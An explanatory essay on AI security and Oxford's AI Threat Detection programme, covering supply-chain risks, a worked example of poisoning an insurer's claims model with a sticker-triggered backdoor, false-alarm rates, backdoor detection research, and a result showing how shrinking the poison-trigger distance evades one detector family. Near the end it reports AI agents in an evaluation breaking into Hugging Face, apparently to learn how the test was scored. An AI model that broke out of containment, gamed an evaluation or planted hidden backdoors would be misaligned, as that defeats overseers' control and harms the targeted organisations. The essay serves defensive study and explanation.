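Sometimes a company has no adoption decision to delay, because the AI arrives in software it already uses. If the supplier of Larkfield's accounting software adds an AI assistant in a routine update, nobody at Larkfield assesses it, because nobody there proposed a project. The white paper recommends keeping an inventory of AI and staying in close touch with suppliers. That is reasonable advice for a bank, but it is harder to follow for a company with two people in its IT department.

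### Buyers and developers

The white paper is for organisations that adopt AI, and they can't fix most of a model's flaws. Larkfield can limit what the chatbot can access, but only the developer can change how the model responds to a hidden instruction. The white paper suggests that leaders use their "purchasing power" to demand products that are secure by design, much as Creese had put her hopes in market demand in 2023. It also calls for clear accountability in the AI supply chain and for incentives to build secure products, but doesn't say who should provide either.

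Purchasing power depends on the buyer's size, which the white paper doesn't discuss. A global bank can negotiate with a model's developer, while Larkfield will probably get the standard contract. Even large customers don't always push for security. The World Economic Forum acknowledged in 2026, writing about suppliers in general, that buyers "may still prioritize cost and efficiency over security". The white paper did reach some developers directly, because its contributors include staff of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but it lists nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

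In one set of breaches, attackers most often got into AI systems through compromised applications, plug-ins and the interfaces that connect programs, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *When AI becomes a weapon in the cybersecurity arms race*. Suppliers make many of these parts, but adopters still have to choose which ones to connect and what data to let them reach.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, took a harder line than Creese and her co-authors. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey report, she called today's language models "constitutively insecure" and said it is dangerous to build them into critical infrastructure before anyone has fixed this. Creese and her co-authors describe an approach in which a system goes live only when the rewards outweigh or justify the risks, but in their sixth step a leader who won't accept the remaining risk adds more controls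 and, presumably, reassesses it. They don't name any use of AI that a company should reject outright.

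## Oxford research on detecting attacks against AI systems

In a 2023 article, Creese complained of the lack of good methods for detecting compromised AI. Nine months later, Oxford announced the Oxford Martin Programme on AI Threat Detection to develop such methods. Creese directs it with Steve Roberts, who works on machine learning in Oxford's engineering department.

### Locks without an alarm

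Recommended security practice combines preventing attacks, detecting them and recovering from them. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on AI Threat Detection*, AI security researchers have mostly worked on prevention, by finding and removing weaknesses. They have "no specific methods" for detecting that someone has compromised an AI system, or for predicting how the harm might spread. Organisations that use AI therefore can't fully apply the recommended practice.

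Creese made the same claim at the launch, saying in the Oxford Martin School's *New programmes focus on AI threats, ‘second-life’ EV batteries* (2024) that "currently we have no means to detect threats compromising the AI systems". She explains that early detection matters because it gives defenders a chance to limit the harm.

The idea goes back to the 2020 World Economic Forum report, in which Creese and her co-authors called for security principles for algorithms. "Secure design" meant that developers should harden AI against adversarial manipulation and make its decisions explainable, so that the people responsible can check them. "Life-cycle management" meant vetting a model repeatedly, since it changes as it takes in new data, and tracking its versions. "Incident management" meant detecting manipulation, limiting the damage and recovering to "a state of algorithmic integrity".

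The Oxford programme works on detection, a part of incident management that recovery also depends on. A company can restore a clean version of its model only if it kept one and knows roughly when the tampering began.

### What the detector would watch

The team wants to build a tool that continuously monitors AI systems for signs of compromise. It would check the input data, the model itself, and the model's interactions with its users and the surrounding computer system. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers to contribute to two new Oxford Martin programmes*, Roberts calls these signs "the fingerprints of compromised AI" and says the tools should look for them at every stage of a system's life.

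The researchers first have to find out how to measure threatening activity, and how a detector's accuracy varies with the type of model and the organisation using it. They also plan to build a database of attacks and AI systems' responses to them. An advert for one of the jobs, the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI Threat Detection*, mentions a library of target models and training datasets. Presumably the team will attack these models in known ways, record what changes, and test whether a detector identifies the attacks.

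A company that has never knowingly suffered an attack has nothing to test its detector on, so the database could be the programme's most useful product. The database's weakness is that real attackers adapt. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* instead proposes contests in which one team tries to poison a model undetected and another tries to detect the poisoning. It also suggests that AI companies may need to keep some details of their checks secret. The Oxford team also has to choose whether to keep its database secret, because publishing it would help other researchers build detectors but also help attackers practise against them.

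### A poisoned claims model

Suppose a car insurer uses AI to pay small claims automatically. Every month it retrains the model on a million past claims, each with a photograph of the damage and a label, "genuine" or "fraudulent". A gang bribes a contractor to add 300 invented claims, all labelled genuine, with photographs of cars that have a small green sticker on the windscreen. The model learns that a green sticker means a genuine claim. This hidden rule is a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger. From then on, the gang submits false claims with photographs showing the sticker, and the insurer pays them.

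*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), from OATML, a machine-learning group in Creese's department, reports that the same small number of poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a small language model and in one trained on over 20 times as much data. The insurer's model processes photographs, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it is a reason not to count on a dataset of a million claims to dilute three hundred poisoned ones.

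Someone might first spot the attack in the training data, where all 300 claims came from one account on one Sunday and the photographs look oddly alike. If that happens before the next retraining, the attack fails. A patient gang would spread the claims over several months.

The model is harder to check. The insurer tests it on 5,000 ordinary claims and it gets 96% right, the same as last month, because none of those cars has a green sticker. A tester might do better by checking which parts of a photograph influence the decision, and might find that the windscreen does even when the damage is to the bumper.

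There are other clues in the surrounding system. The contractor logged in at an unusual hour, and three months later payments to one garage have doubled. The insurer has lost money by then, but someone can notice the rise in payments without understanding the model.

Users may also notice attacks, but not reliably. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) describes people living with an AI-controlled heating system while researchers attacked it. Two participants attributed their success in spotting one type of attack to understanding how the AI weighed temperature against price. Another, Theo, missed every attack of that type. A fellow participant pointed out that his routine would have worked if he had looked during the attack, which supports continuous monitoring by software.

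### Why false alarms matter

The insurer now buys a detector that checks every claim as it arrives. Of the 10,000 claims a day, two come from the gang. The detector catches 90% of the gang's claims and wrongly flags only 1% of the honest ones, but that 1% produces about 100 false alarms a day, compared with about two real ones. At 15 minutes each, the alarms take about 25 hours of work a day. Fewer than one in fifty is real, so staff will soon start dismissing them unread.

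Ordinary security teams know the problem well. *99% false positives*, a 2022 study co-written by Louise Axon of the Oxford programme, covers security analysts' views on alarms.

Combining signals can reduce false alarms. Suppose the insurer adds a second, equally accurate detector that monitors payments to garages, and investigates only when both detectors go off. If the detectors' mistakes are unrelated, false alarms fall from 100 a day to one, so most of the remaining alarms are real. The share of the gang's claims that the insurer catches also falls, but only from 90% to 81%.

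In practice, the two detectors' mistakes are often related. Both may flag a legitimate garage because it has just opened in a new town. The programme's plan to study how accuracy varies between organisations is therefore important, since a detector that works well for one insurer could produce too many false alarms for another.

### No published results yet

Creese, Axon, Michael Goldsmith and their colleagues seem to have published no papers from the programme, and the programme's page lists aims but no findings. In July 2026, Axon's University of Oxford staff page, *Louise Axon-Jones*, still described the detection tool as something the programme "aims to create", and listed no papers from it.

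The team has not announced a working detector or a finished database, but this doesn't show that the work has failed. The programme was hiring researchers in early 2025, and security papers can take a year or more to appear. However, the two research posts it advertised were due to end on 31 August 2026. The researcher in one of them, described in the University of Oxford's *Research Associate on AI Threat Detection* (2024), was to work mainly under Creese's direction.

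Creese also supervises related doctoral work, though the students' papers are not results of the programme. She and Roberts supervise Benjamin Etheridge, who studies how to make machine learning withstand attacks, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Benjamin Etheridge*. She and the Oxford computer scientist Yarin Gal supervise Xander Davies, who studies how to attack and understand the safeguards of advanced AI, according to OATML's *Xander Davies*.

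### Do detection methods exist?

Taken literally, the claim that there were no specific detection methods was already wrong in 2024. The bibliography of *RPP* (2026) includes "Neural Cleanse" and "Spectral Signatures", two well-known techniques for finding backdoors, both several years older than the programme. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, also from before the launch, describes a simple test of a model's internal activity that can reveal when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. The researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, so they knew what to look for. They also showed how little the outputs reveal. When one of their models misbehaved, it wrote almost the same code as usual, but with a security hole that only someone who knew that kind of flaw would spot.

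More detection methods are available in 2026. *RPP* describes a way to find poisoned training examples with a mathematical guarantee, even when some categories have far fewer examples than others, as fraud does in an insurer's records. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe several methods for finding backdoors and their triggers, but they think much of the research on poisoning doesn't match the threats that matter. Some developers have begun to use simple tests of models' internal activity in live products.

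The December 2024 job advert said, more carefully, that there was no way to "effectively" detect a compromise. That claim is much better supported. *AI Integrity*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes data audits, model audits and live monitoring as all "significantly underdeveloped". It also says market incentives alone are unlikely to fix this, whereas Creese hoped in 2023 that they would.

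There is also a mathematical reason for caution. One family of detectors looks for inputs where the model's output is unusually sensitive to small changes. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, a paper from Oxford's Mathematical Institute not known to be part of the programme, works out how strong this warning sign is in a simplified neural network:

warning sign = (r² / ℓ⁴) × (effect of the attack)²

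In this result, r is the distance between the poisoned examples and the input that triggers the backdoor, and ℓ is the distance over which the model treats two inputs as alike. When r is a tenth of ℓ, the attack has 99.5% of its full strength. Halving r from there cuts the warning sign to about a quarter and makes the attack slightly stronger. An attacker who makes r small enough has a working backdoor that this kind of detector can't detect.

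In Granziol's experiments with image-recognition networks, attacks also began to succeed before the warning sign appeared. Training a network to be less sensitive weakened the backdoors, but also made the network less accurate on ordinary images. The proof covers only this family of detectors, not checks on the insurer's login records or its payments to garages, so it supports the Oxford plan to watch more than the model.

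Limited access to the AI system is another obstacle, which the programme's public pages don't discuss. A company that rents its AI from a supplier usually can't inspect the training data or look inside the model. It can monitor only the inputs, the outputs and what happens around the system. Methods that need the model's internals are therefore useful mainly to developers, while Creese is concerned with all the organisations that use AI.

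### The 2025 conference on international cooperation

A backdoor in a supplier's model affects customers in many countries, and any customer that discovers it needs a way to warn the others. The 2020 report had already called for information-sharing that could handle attacks on algorithms. The Capacity Centre's 2025 conference covered international cooperation more broadly.

According to the summary by the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, speakers thought fragmented debates were delaying a consistent international approach. Rules in the European Union, the United States and China were diverging, and international standards for AI security were at an early stage. Governments were also negotiating on AI and cybersecurity in separate forums, which risked conflicting results. The summary mentions extreme market power in a few organisations in two unnamed countries, and warns that rules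 made without developing countries may ignore their problems.

The proposed remedies included inclusive talks, links between the separate negotiations, and security tools that work across borders. Most of these are too general to disagree with, and the summary doesn't include who should act or by when. A more concrete suggestion from the research day was an "AI bill of materials", which would list the components of an AI system so that a hospital, for example, could check whether it uses a model recently found to be poisoned.

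The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre also presented a National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric, which countries can use to assess how well prepared they are. Mongolia and Cyprus had tried it earlier in 2025 and described their experience. The centre says the metric is part of its work with the UK government, but does not give either country's results.

The summary doesn't record how many speakers held each view, and none of these conclusions is a statement by Creese. Her published remarks on cooperation are from Davos in 2024.

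### When the AI is the intruder

The Oxford programme is particularly concerned with "malicious actors who have managed to access" AI systems. In July 2026, however, the attackers were AI agents themselves. OpenAI was testing the agents in a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

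This did not require an outsider to poison the agents' data or hijack the agents. A detector built to find tampering could have correctly found none and still missed the danger. For Hugging Face, this was like any other attack on its systems, so ordinary threat detection was the relevant defence.

Part of the Oxford plan would still be useful. A tool that monitors how an AI system interacts with the computers around it could detect misbehavior without identifying the cause. In a hacking test, though, the agent is supposed to attack, so the tool has to check the target of each attack instead of flagging them all. An agent that should stay inside a closed test network has no good reason to contact an outside company, so alarms about such connections would rarely be false.

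*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) treats an organisation's trusted AI as a possible insider threat, and argues that conventional cybersecurity can't address this threat. The comparison fits Creese's earlier work on insiders. An insurer guards against its own claims handlers as well as outside intruders, and could guard against its AI agents in the same way, by limiting what each can access and looking for behaviour that doesn't fit its job.

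Creese does not appear to have commented publicly on the July case. Her name is not on *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which 420 scientists, including Gal, signed in October after several such incidents. This is only weak evidence of her opinion, since many experts sign no open letters. To prevent such incidents, the signatories want developers to keep AI models with hacking skills disconnected from the internet by default. They also want an international body to record every failure of containment, and they want the reports eventually made public. Researchers who build detectors could then test them on real cases as well as on attacks they staged themselves.
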